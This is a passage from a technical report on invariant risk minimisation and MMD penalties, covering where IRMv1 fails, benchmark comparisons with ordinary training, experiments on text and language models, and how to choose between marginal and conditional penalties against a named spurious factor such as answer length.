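This second pair of solutions uses the spurious feature. The one with the positive sign has the lowest training loss of all four, so IRMv1 approaches it as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows. The losses below are half the mean squared error, and in the test X2 matches the label only 10% of the time:

| Predictor | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Loss, env. 1 | Loss, env. 2 | Loss, test |
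|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty has increased the weight on the spurious feature by about a third, and the test loss is higher than ERM's.

This happens because the derivative measures only how the loss would change if every output were multiplied by the same factor. When both features are +1, the IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, it outputs 0.294, but the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5. The first output is too high and the second is too low, and their errors cancel in the derivative. Full IRM checks each case separately, so it rejects this predictor.

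Adding more environments would not help, because IRMv1's constraint leads to the same predictor for any number of them, as long as X2 matches the label more than 72% of the time in each. The extra solutions exist only when $a^2 > 1/2$, meaning that X1 matches the label more than 85.4% of the time (or less than 14.6%). For the logistic loss, the threshold is about 92%. Colored MNIST, at 75%, falls below both. The failure therefore arises when the invariant feature is a very good predictor, as the shape of a cow presumably is.

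The effect was weaker in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method, with random settings, on a version of Colored MNIST with the new rates, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the test rather than worse. The failure was clearer in networks that processed shape and colour separately, which are closer to the two-feature problem.

Sampling error makes it harder to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$. In another example with three environments, shifting the match rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, meant that only the zero predictor satisfied the strict constraint. IRMv1's solution hardly changed at a moderate $\lambda$, but above a certain value it switched abruptly to the zero predictor. The penalty has to be strong enough to offset a spurious predictor's lower loss but weak enough to tolerate noise, and Kamath and colleagues know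 of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

Full IRM can also fail when there is more than one invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which two features both have a stable relationship with the label, but the second is often zero, and therefore uninformative, in some environments. IRM picks the second feature if it is seldom zero in the training environments. The resulting predictor's loss can then rise to 0.50 in other environments, which is no better than guessing, while a predictor using the first feature would have stayed at 0.47.

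### Large networks that fit every label

In these examples, the model cannot memorise individual data points, but large networks can, and they often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. This greatly weakens IRMv1's penalty, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy in each environment. A network that has memorised the labels predicts them correctly and with high confidence in every environment, whichever features it relies on. If every training example has a logit of 20 in the right direction, the derivative that the penalty squares is about −0.00000004, so even with a weight of 100,000 the penalty is less than a billionth.

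*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves a general bound. If the training losses add up to at most $\delta$, then in every environment

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2 \le 2L\delta$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative can change as $w$ changes. A low training loss is therefore enough for a low penalty. Similar training environments make this worse, since a spurious feature can then keep the loss low in all of them. In an experiment on Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, a standard image network, the IRMv1 penalty stayed close to zero over the last 50 passes through the data, yet the network did worse in the test than versions whose penalty remained higher.

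The problem extends beyond IRMv1. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers on data with many more dimensions than examples, drawn from two environments that differ only in the strength of a spurious signal. It proves that, for suitable signal strengths, any method that separates all the training examples by some margin will, with 99% probability, produce a classifier with an error of at least 50% in the worst environment. Invariant classifiers that fit all the data exist in this setting, but no method can reliably tell them apart from the others. A two-stage algorithm that doesn't have to fit every example can get the worst-case error as low as desired.

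The proof treats the classifier as a weighted sum of the training examples, because any other component has almost no effect on its use of either signal. To separate the examples by a margin, the classifier must put enough total weight on those from the first environment. Those examples also carry the spurious signal, which dominates when it is stronger than the invariant one. The theorem concerns a simple model and does not show that every large network fails, but it gives a reason to stop training early or limit the network's capacity. *Distribution Extrapolation* cites work in which pruning a large network, to reduce what it could fit, made IRMv1 effective again.

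### How IRM compares with ordinary training

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the original IRM paper, released DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods. It trains and tunes every method in the same way and tests it on an environment left out of training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) describes the suite as including coloured and rotated digits and five collections of real images. The main finding was that carefully tuned ERM could match or beat many of the specialised methods.

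IRM's test performance depends heavily on how researchers choose settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate. They can pick the settings that do best on held-out data from the training environments or on data from the test environment, which a developer would not normally have. Using data from the training environments puts IRM at a disadvantage, because a model that uses the spurious feature scores better there. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original Colored MNIST experiment used test data to choose IRM's settings but chose ERM's arbitrarily. When they repeated the experiment with squared error, IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 network with the best value of the training objective did notably worse on the test data than a model that always outputs zero.

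On real images the differences are smaller. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists scores, apparently from DomainBed, for PACS, a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. ERM averaged 85.5% and IRM 83.5%. IRM fell furthest below ERM on cartoons (76.4% against 80.8%) and sketches (76.1% against 79.3%).

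*Distribution Extrapolation* provides a more recent comparison that includes IRM. Its authors, Yoshida and Slavakis, trained ResNet-18 on four data sets. Colored FashionMNIST is a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The last row is their own variant, which the next part explains:

| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
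|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with extrapolation (variance form) | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

IRMv1 more than doubled the accuracy of ERM on the two coloured data sets, but it was about level with ERM on PACS and VLCS, where the environments differ mainly in the style or source of the images. IRM may be of little use there because the training environments don't contain spurious links of clearly different strengths.

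A larger benchmark did not test IRM but suggests that ERM is still hard to beat. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains, although their results vary more than this suggests. The best method beat ERM by 1 point on sentiment analysis but by 8 points on diagnosing motor faults. No method was best on every task, and one that led on kitchen videos with sound scored below ERM on motor faults.

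### What the main repairs address

Krueger and colleagues proposed V-REx in 2020, which replaces IRMv1's derivative with the variance of the losses across environments:

$$\min_\Phi \ \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi)\big)$$

This solves the problem in the two-feature example, where equal losses require either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a = 1.25$. The second option has a loss of at least 0.28, so a large penalty leads to the invariant predictor, whose loss is 0.18. However, V-REx also penalises an invariant rule whose errors are larger in some environments than in others, such as the rule that uses X1 alone in the chain example from the previous section. It also doesn't solve the other problems. The sum of two spurious features has the same loss in both environments, and a network that has memorised all the labels has a loss near zero everywhere, so the variance is negligible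 in both cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their theorems extend to this penalty.

IRM Games, by Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, addresses the difficulty of the two-level optimisation. Each environment has its own classifier, the model averages them, and training searches for a Nash equilibrium, where changing one environment's classifier alone would not lower that environment's loss. This avoids the derivative penalty but adds no information about which features are stable. In the Gaussian example, the same classifier for the sum is best in both environments, so changing it would not lower the loss in either.

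Adding an information bottleneck to IRM penalises the amount of information in the representation. It is meant for cases where several representations satisfy the constraint and the spurious features are redundant, so removing them does not raise the loss. It is less suited to the Gaussian example, where removing the sum would lower training accuracy from 99% to 84%. The evidence on real images is modest. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran a version that adds the bottleneck to ERM instead of IRM. On the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, this version scored 50.3%, above ERM's 49.0% but below the 56.4% originally reported for it. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects, it scored 65.6%, below ERM's 67.1%.

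Distribution extrapolation is designed for environments that are too similar and networks that fit them too closely. It squares the derivative for each example before averaging, so errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. The new penalty is also linear in the data distribution, so it can be calculated for environments that nobody has collected. In the original small data set, for example, weighting the two environments by 2 and −1 represents an environment in which X2 matches the label 70% of the time (2 × 80% − 90%), and weights of 8 and −7 would reproduce the test environment. One form of the method penalises the worst such combination within a set limit, and the other penalises the variance of the penalties.

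On a synthetic regression problem with two similar environments, the worst-case form reduced the error in the invariant weights by 72% compared with IRMv1. On the four image data sets, the variance form raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while the worst-case form lowered it to 68.0%. However, the new penalty is positive even for an invariant predictor when the labels are noisy, and it still disappears once a network fits every label with near certainty. It also extrapolates only along differences already present between the training environments, so, like IRM, it could not expose X2 if X2 matched the label equally often in both environments.

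## Does invariant risk minimisation help on text and language models?

On text, IRM has helped mainly when researchers built the environments around a spurious feature they already knew about. The early tests summarised by Grunenwald and colleagues showed this pattern. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested IRM on *WILDS*, a benchmark of naturally occurring differences between sources of data or groups of people, and found no consistent advantage over ERM, including on text.

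In the same year, Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. IRM helped little when the environments were the genres of MNLI, a standard data set. It did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. For example, negation words in inference data often signal a contradiction, and this may be equally true in every genre.

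*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2022) adapted IRM Games, the version of IRM with a separate classifier for each environment, to train language models. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the benefits were clearer in controlled experiments on removing a bias than across broad collections of text. *Causal-Debias* (2023) targeted demographic bias more specifically. It changes the factors linked to that bias and adds an invariance loss during fine-tuning, which reduced stereotyped associations without harming performance on the main task.

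### A controlled test on three kinds of text

Grunenwald and colleagues suspected that the mixed record might come from treating all spurious features alike. They compared the three origins described in the first section, where the label generates the feature, the label and feature share a hidden cause, or selection links them. They built each origin into three classification tasks: whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description is for a thriller or a romance. The data sets contain between 88,000 and 128,000 texts.

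The model was deliberately simple, with a linear classifier predicting each text's label from 768 numbers produced by DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters. ERM and IRMv1 trained only the linear classifier, so any difference in their results comes from the training objective. Memorisation weakens IRMv1's penalty in large networks, but a classifier this small can't memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels.

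For the first two origins, the researchers inserted neutral words such as "moon" and "sun" throughout the text. For selection, they used properties that the texts already had. In the film data, 70% of the descriptions in one environment and 90% in the other were either long romances or short thrillers, and the test contained only short romances and long thrillers. Article length played a similar part in the news data, and star ratings did so in the book reviews. The test reversed the spurious link in every case:

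| Test accuracy, ERM → IRM | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates the feature | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data that resembled the training mixture, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it discarded features that still worked there. The film result under selection is the closest to the problem of answer length, since text length was the feature that misled ERM.

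The researchers then varied how much the environments differed. They widened the gap between the environments' match rates between feature and label, while keeping the average at 85%. For the hidden common cause, they varied the noise in the inserted word instead. A small gap was often enough to improve test accuracy, and wider gaps tended to improve it further.

The film task also tests the role of causal direction. A film's genre influences the words in its description, whereas a news article's content determines its topic. When the label influences the text, IRM depends on the classes having the same proportions in every environment. Suppose a word occurs in 80% of romances and 20% of thrillers everywhere. If the genres are equally common, a description containing the word has an 80% chance of belonging to a romance. If only a fifth of the films are romances, the chance falls to 50%. The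 word is still equally frequent within each genre, but the best prediction from it has changed, so IRM would treat it as unstable. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced throughout, and acknowledge that their result doesn't cover changes in class proportions.

### How far the gains depend on the set-up

Part of IRM's gain comes from making the real signal less reliable. In the experiments where the label generates the feature, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels so that the meaning of the text would not outweigh the inserted words. They also tried other settings on the news data. With no flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7% in the reversed test and IRM, at its default penalty weight of 100, scored 73.3%. With 25% flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. ERM therefore did well on this data when the text itself predicted the label reliably enough. On book reviews,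 though, IRM led by 26 points even without flipped labels.

As in the original Colored MNIST experiment, the researchers chose the penalty weight based on accuracy on reversed data. Most results changed by only a few points between weights of 50 and 125, but on news data with selection and 20% label noise, raising the weight from 100 to 125 lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%.

IRM's gains are least certain under a hidden common cause. In the search over settings, ERM beat all four versions of IRM on every data set and at every level of label noise. On news without label noise, ERM scored 87.5% and the best version of IRM scored 84.5%. In the main results for the same data set, also under a hidden common cause, ERM scored 24.4% and IRM scored 69.9%. Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain the conflict, and they write that IRM won throughout. The evidence is firmer for features that the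 label generates, because there the search agrees closely with the main results.

### Gender in biographies and actors in reviews

Inserted words are artificial spurious features, so the researchers added two experiments with more realistic ones. The first used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained a model to tell them apart. The model never received gender as an input, but names and pronouns often reveal it.

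They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test set. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, again so that gender could compete with each profession's vocabulary as a predictor. Over ten pairs, average test accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and IRM was more accurate on every pair.

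ERM relied on gender most when the professions were otherwise hard to tell apart. On the five pairs that DistilBERT represented most similarly, ERM's accuracy was 28.3% and IRM's was 72.3%. On the five most dissimilar pairs, the figures were 58.4% and 85.3%. Results varied widely between individual pairs. On attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. On DJs and paralegals, the average gain was 6.6 points, but it varied so much between the three runs that the true gain could easily be zero.

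The second experiment used film reviews and actors' names, which already carry associations from DistilBERT's original training. In 5% of the training reviews, the researchers replaced a name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. Freeman's always went with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones in one environment, and the match rate was 85% in the other. They tested each review unchanged, with the matching name and with the misleading name. The table gives accuracy over all three versions, followed by how far accuracy fell when the misleading name replaced the original:

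| | ERM | IRM, weight 10 | IRM, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall test accuracy | 73.9% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| Average fall with a misleading name | 18.6 points | 14.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Fall on negative reviews | 22.1 points | 17.9 points | 14.8 points |
| Fall on positive reviews | 15.1 points | 11.4 points | −5.1 points |

A light penalty removed only a little of the reliance on names. The heavy penalty removed much more but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and even on unchanged reviews the model did 4.3 points worse than ERM. The average fall of 4.9 points makes the heavy penalty look better than it was, because it combines two effects that partly cancel. On negative reviews the misleading name still lowered accuracy considerably, while on positive reviews Sandler's name made the model more accurate, so the penalty had reversed the model's response to the name.

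The best weight also depended on how common the names were. When the researchers put the names into 25% of the reviews, a weight of 50 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and reduced the average fall from 29.1 points to 11.5. Finding this weight required test reviews with the names swapped, so the researchers had to know the spurious feature to tune the method as well as to build the environments.

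In all of these experiments, the researchers picked a feature and set its strength in each environment. The link between gender and profession exists in the original biographies, but the rates of 99% and 80% come from resampling. Grunenwald and colleagues propose testing naturally occurring environments and fully trained language models next. The earlier results on genres and on WILDS give little reason to expect the same gains there.

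### Building environments for reasoning

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, built environments for a larger model by rewriting its training problems. They studied distillation, in which a small model learns from worked solutions that a stronger model has written. A small model may learn to solve a problem about dollar amounts but fail on the same arithmetic in a problem about drug doses.

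GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of each of 50,000 reasoning problems as a graph of steps and dependencies. It then wrote four problems with that structure, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science, along with their solutions. Discarding sets whose logic or number of steps didn't match left 39,000 sets of four. Each subject served as an environment.

The method doesn't use IRM's penalty. For each set, it calculates the gradient, meaning the direction in which training would change every weight, separately for the four versions. It then averages them and shrinks the result for weights on which they disagree:

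$$g_d = \bar g_d\, e^{-\tau V_d}$$

Here $\bar g_d$ is the average gradient for weight $d$, $V_d$ is its variance across the four subjects and $\tau$ is 0.5. If the four gradients are all 1, the variance is 0 and the weight changes as usual. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. Cheng and colleagues reason that logic common to all four versions should push a weight the same way in each, while vocabulary that helps in only one subject should not. They also prove a bound on the loss under new conditions, but the proof assumes that the weights separate cleanly into invariant and spurious ones, which they concede is unlikely in a large language model.

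They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, through a small set of added weights. IRM was one of the methods they compared:

| Out-of-distribution accuracy | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% | 60.8% |
| Invariant Gradient Alignment | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% | 71.6% |

IRM's average gain over ERM was 3.0 points. It also gained 1.8 points on data like the training data, so most of the improvement was not specific to new conditions. In the DistilBERT experiments, by contrast, IRM always lost accuracy on familiar data.

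Even the 3-point gain is uncertain, because the ERM baseline may be too low. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained on all four subjects and averaged the gradients without shrinking them. This is close to ERM, and by their description the ERM baseline used the same problems. But this version scored 75.1% on ARB, 10 points above ERM and 6 above IRM, and they do not explain the difference. If 75.1% is the fairer baseline, shrinking the gradients adds 4.3 points on ARB rather than 14.3, and IRM may have added nothing.

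The test conditions were also less new than they sound. ARB is a set of graduate-level questions, and Cheng and colleagues withheld its law and biology questions from training, but the rewritten problems include both law and biological reasoning. They did keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. Without that precaution, accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2%, because the model had already been trained on problems with the same structure in other subjects.

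Rewriting problems creates environments that no natural data set offers, and nobody has to list the words that might mislead the model. However, a feature that helps equally in all four subjects produces similar gradients in each, so the method does not remove it. The number of reasoning steps could be such a feature, since the filter requires it to be nearly the same in every version of a problem. Any habit of GPT-4.5 could be another, since it wrote all the versions.

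### Error types as environments

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use IRM to explain a result rather than to train a model. Developers who train models on worked solutions usually discard those with a wrong final answer. Tian and colleagues had one model write solutions to mathematics problems, then trained other models on equal numbers of complete solutions that were either all correct or all incorrect.

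Training on wrong solutions led to better performance on other subjects than training on right ones. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% in mathematics either way, but on general reasoning it averaged 66.2% after training on wrong solutions and 51.4% after training on right ones. Across five models, wrong solutions raised general reasoning scores by an average of 12 points more than right ones did. When the training problems came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the advantage in mathematics averaged 2 points, and two of the five models did slightly better with right solutions.

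Tian and colleagues suggest that each type of error acts as an environment. Wrong solutions often contain sound steps, and a model trained on many types of error might learn the reasoning that is useful across all of them. However, training used neither environments nor an invariance penalty. The models learned from the pooled solutions by ordinary fine-tuning, which is ERM, and Gemini-2.5-Pro assigned the error types for the analysis. The errors were also less varied than this explanation requires, since 2,599 of the 3,660 in mathematics fell into just one of the nine categories.

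Using this partition for IRM also breaks Peters and colleagues' rule for invariant causal prediction, which is to divide data only by something the label doesn't affect. The label here is the text the model learns to produce, and the type of error is a property of that text. The proof behind invariant prediction therefore doesn't apply to these environments.

Tian and colleagues also offer explanations that don't involve invariance. The loss fell more slowly on wrong solutions, which may have limited overfitting, and the resulting models spread their probability over more possible next words while reasoning. Their training method, GLOW, builds on the first explanation by giving more weight to examples whose loss has fallen little since the previous pass through the data. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on right and wrong solutions together, GLOW raised its general reasoning score from 65.6% to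 67.3%. A more direct test of the IRM explanation would keep the number of wrong solutions fixed and change only the mix of error types.

### Invariance as a goal for language models

Lopez-Paz makes a broader case for invariance in *Against All Likelihood*, an essay without experiments. Language models learn to give high probability to their training text, so a model would learn to repeat that Berlin is the capital of France if the claim appeared there often enough. A person would want to hear the claim from newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias before believing it, and would dismiss it if one large source made it and all the others disagreed. He concludes that agreement across sources is a better guide to truth than frequency in a single body of text.

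He accepts that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited, and attributes this partly to the labels. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" reveals little about how it reached that answer. A language model can write out its reasoning, which might mention the water in the background. Comparing these explanations across environments could expose spurious features that comparing labels would miss. This depends on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model reached its answer, and he notes that it may not.

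Lopez-Paz's proposal applies mainly after training. Given a question, the model lists perspectives that might change the answer. For a set of symptoms, these could be the views of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The model answers from each perspective, then identifies what the answers have in common, or declines to answer if they share nothing. An optional last step fine-tunes the model on the common answer. Only this step would make invariance part of training, and Lopez-Paz doesn't develop it into an objective that anyone could compare with IRM or ERM.

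Lopez-Paz argues that no training set can cover every condition a deployed model will meet, because the world keeps producing new ones. He is responding to the objection that a large enough training set would contain every correlation under every condition, so ordinary training could sort the stable correlations from the rest. His argument is a reason to want invariance, but it doesn't show that his procedure would achieve it.

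The proposal would have the model choose the environments, shifting some of the pre-specification away from the designer. Lopez-Paz points out that the answers would still come from one model with one training history. Changing the perspective can reveal an answer that depends on the question's framing, but not an error that runs through all the training text. To find such errors, he suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments. A model that had learned to prefer long answers could likewise prefer them from every perspective it proposed.

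## How does an MMD penalty remove a named factor?

When no available partition of the data exposes a spurious feature, a designer who suspects a particular factor Z, such as the length of an answer, can penalise the model for depending on it. The penalty, added to the training loss, measures how far apart the model's sets of outputs are for examples with different values of Z. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

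### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Comparing averages is not enough. Suppose a model scores every short answer 0, half of the long answers −1 and the other half +1. Both groups average 0, yet the scores clearly depend on length. Squaring the scores first would reveal this, because the averages would then be 0 and 1. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, generalise the idea by taking the largest difference in means over a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions:

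$$\text{MMD}[\mathcal{F},p,q] = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\big)$$

The class of functions has to be rich enough that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same, but narrow enough that a finite sample gives a good estimate of the MMD. If it contained every bounded continuous function, one of them could be high at exactly the points in the first sample and low at those in the second, and any two samples would look different.

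Gretton and colleagues use a class of functions that comes from a kernel, which is a measure of similarity $k(x,y)$ between two points. The largest difference then has a formula, so there is no need to search for the function that achieves it:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the first distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the second. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

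A linear kernel, $k(x,y) = xy$, reduces this to the squared difference in means, which is zero in the example. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$, gives zero only if the distributions are identical. With $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 1 among the short answers, 0.568 among the long ones and 0.607 between the groups, so the squared MMD is 1 + 0.568 − 1.213, or 0.355. (The worked examples in this section are original to this report.)

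The result depends heavily on the bandwidth $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 10$, the same scores give a squared MMD of only 0.00007. A kernel far wider than the distances between the points mainly compares the groups' averages, much as a linear kernel does. If the kernel is too narrow, each point resembles only itself, so a sample contains almost no information about whether the groups overlap. Gretton and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the combined sample, but call this a heuristic and leave the best choice open.

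In training, only samples are available. With $m$ outputs from one group and $n$ from the other, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

This estimate can be negative. Another version also counts each point's similarity to itself, which keeps the result at zero or above but biases it upwards. The bias is large in small samples. If one group has outputs 0 and 1 and the other has 1 and 2, the unbiased estimate at $\sigma = 1$ is 0.04 and the biased one is 0.43.

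Batch size therefore affects the bias of the MMD estimate. When the two distributions are identical, the true MMD is zero, but Gretton and colleagues show that the biased estimate of the MMD (not squared) can average up to $\sqrt{2/m}$ for a Gaussian kernel and $m$ points in each group. This limit is 0.06 with 512 points per group and 0.35 with 16, while the largest possible MMD is 1.41. Larger batches take more computation, however, because the number of similarities to calculate grows with the square of the batch size.

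### From a distance to a penalty

For a factor with two values, Veitch and colleagues add the MMD to the ordinary loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big] + \lambda\,\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\ P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\big)$$

They call this marginal regularisation, because it compares the groups without regard to the label. Each training step calculates the penalty on the current batch. The penalty is zero if the model's outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so the model can still use any feature that is unrelated to Z.

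Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, in batches of 1,024 texts. They applied a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10 to the logarithms of the model's probabilities and tried penalty weights up to 128. A kernel this wide probably compares mainly the average log-probabilities, unless the log-probabilities differ by close to 10.

Answer length has too many values to compare each with every other. *Beyond Reward Hacking* therefore sorts answers into $M$ bins by length and adds up the MMD over pairs of bins:

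$$\sum_{m<m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(f),\ P_{m'}(f)\big)$$

where $P_m(f)$ is the distribution of outputs in bin $m$. Three bins need 3 comparisons, while ten need 45. The number of bins involves a compromise. With few bins, the score can rise with length inside each bin at no cost, provided that every bin ends up with the same distribution of scores. With many bins, each one contains few answers from any batch, which makes the estimates noisy. A batch of 128 answers spread over ten bins leaves about 13 in each.

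### Counterfactual invariance

An MMD penalty makes the outputs statistically independent of Z. A designer usually wants something stronger, which is that changing Z in a particular example would leave its prediction unchanged. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. If $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been had Z been $z$, with all else fixed, the condition is

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all values } z, z'$$

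If a review's sentiment shouldn't affect its predicted helpfulness to readers, then changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't change the prediction.

Ordinary data can't confirm this, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a consequence that they can test on such data. They define $X_{\perp Z}$ as the part of the input that Z does not influence, and prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on this part. If $X_{\perp Z}$ is independent of Z in the data, the predictions of any counterfactually invariant model must also be independent of Z.

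Independence from $Z$ doesn't imply counterfactual invariance, which requires that changing $Z$ leave the prediction for each example unchanged. Suppose $X_{\perp Z}$ is a fair coin flip, and a model outputs the flip as it is when $Z$ is 0 but reverses it when $Z$ is 1. The output is 1 half the time in both groups, so the MMD is zero with any kernel, yet changing $Z$ would reverse every prediction. The ordinary loss gives some protection against this particular model, because reversing an informative feature in half the examples makes the predictions worse.

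Independence can also be misleading if some values of Z are missing from the training data, or if an unrecorded common cause influences both Z and the text. The first problem arises in Veitch and colleagues' review data, where the star-rating proxy for sentiment compares one or two stars with four or five, so the penalty does not directly control how the model treats three-star reviews. They consider the gap between independence and counterfactual invariance a fundamental limit of observational data.

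### Choosing between a marginal and a conditional penalty

$X_{\perp Z}$ is not always independent of Z. The rating of a film influences the words in its reviews. If horror films in the data have higher ratings than other films, enthusiastic words will be more common in reviews of horror, even though genre doesn't produce them. A penalty that required the outputs to be independent of genre would then discourage the model from using enthusiasm. Among films with the same rating, however, enthusiasm and genre are unrelated. Veitch and colleagues therefore also define a conditional penalty, which compares the groups separately within each label:

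$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\ P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\big)$$

When the text influences the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful, the marginal penalty is the right one instead. In the earlier example, book reviews are both more upbeat and more likely to receive helpful votes. The amount of detail in a review can still be independent of its sentiment over all the data, but the two become linked among reviews that readers marked as helpful. A helpful review with little detail probably got its votes because it is about a book, so it is also more likely to be upbeat.

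The theorem that gives the rule distinguishes three cases:

| Direction of influence | Source of the link between Z and the label | Appropriate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Label influences text | Common cause or selection | Conditional |
| Text influences label | Common cause, no selection | Marginal |
| Text influences label | Selection, no common cause | Conditional |

The last case also requires the link to be purely spurious, meaning that once Z and $X_{\perp Z}$ are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. If the text influences the label and the data have both a common cause and selection, the theorem supports neither penalty.

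Most preference data for reward models are like the helpfulness votes in that annotators read the answers before choosing one. In RLCD, the conversation data from the first section, the label came before the answers. Two data sets with the same bias towards length may therefore need different penalties.

Applying the marginal and conditional penalties together is risky because they can conflict. Suppose that the label and Z each have two values and are correlated. If the outputs are independent of Z within each label, any link between the outputs and the label also creates a link between the outputs and Z over all the data. Only outputs that carry no information about the label can then satisfy both conditions. The same conflict arises in work on fairness, where the marginal condition is called demographic parity and the conditional one is called equalised odds.

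### What the wrong penalty does to the small data set

The small data set from the first section shows the danger when Z is the spurious feature X2. The label comes first there and generates both features, so the conditional penalty is the right one. In the pooled training data, X1 matches the label 75% of the time and X2 matches it 85% of the time. When X2 is 1, the label is 1 in 85% of cases, so X1 is 1 in

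$$0.85\times 0.75 + 0.15\times 0.25 = 67.5\%$$

of them. When X2 is 0, X1 is 1 in only 32.5% of cases. A marginal penalty with a linear kernel therefore charges a model that outputs X1 the square of 0.35, or 0.1225, although X1 is the feature the designer wants to keep. Within each label, X1 is equally common whether X2 is 0 or 1, so the conditional penalty is zero.

The marginal penalty can also make a model depend on Z in the opposite direction. For a model that outputs $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the difference in means between the two groups is $0.35w_1 + w_2$. To make this zero while still using $X_1$, the model has to give $X_2$ a weight of $-0.35w_1$. Within each label the difference is $w_2$, so the conditional penalty removes $X_2$.

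The next table gives the best models under each constraint, with the features and the label coded as −1 and +1. The losses are half the mean squared error at three rates of agreement between X2 and the label:

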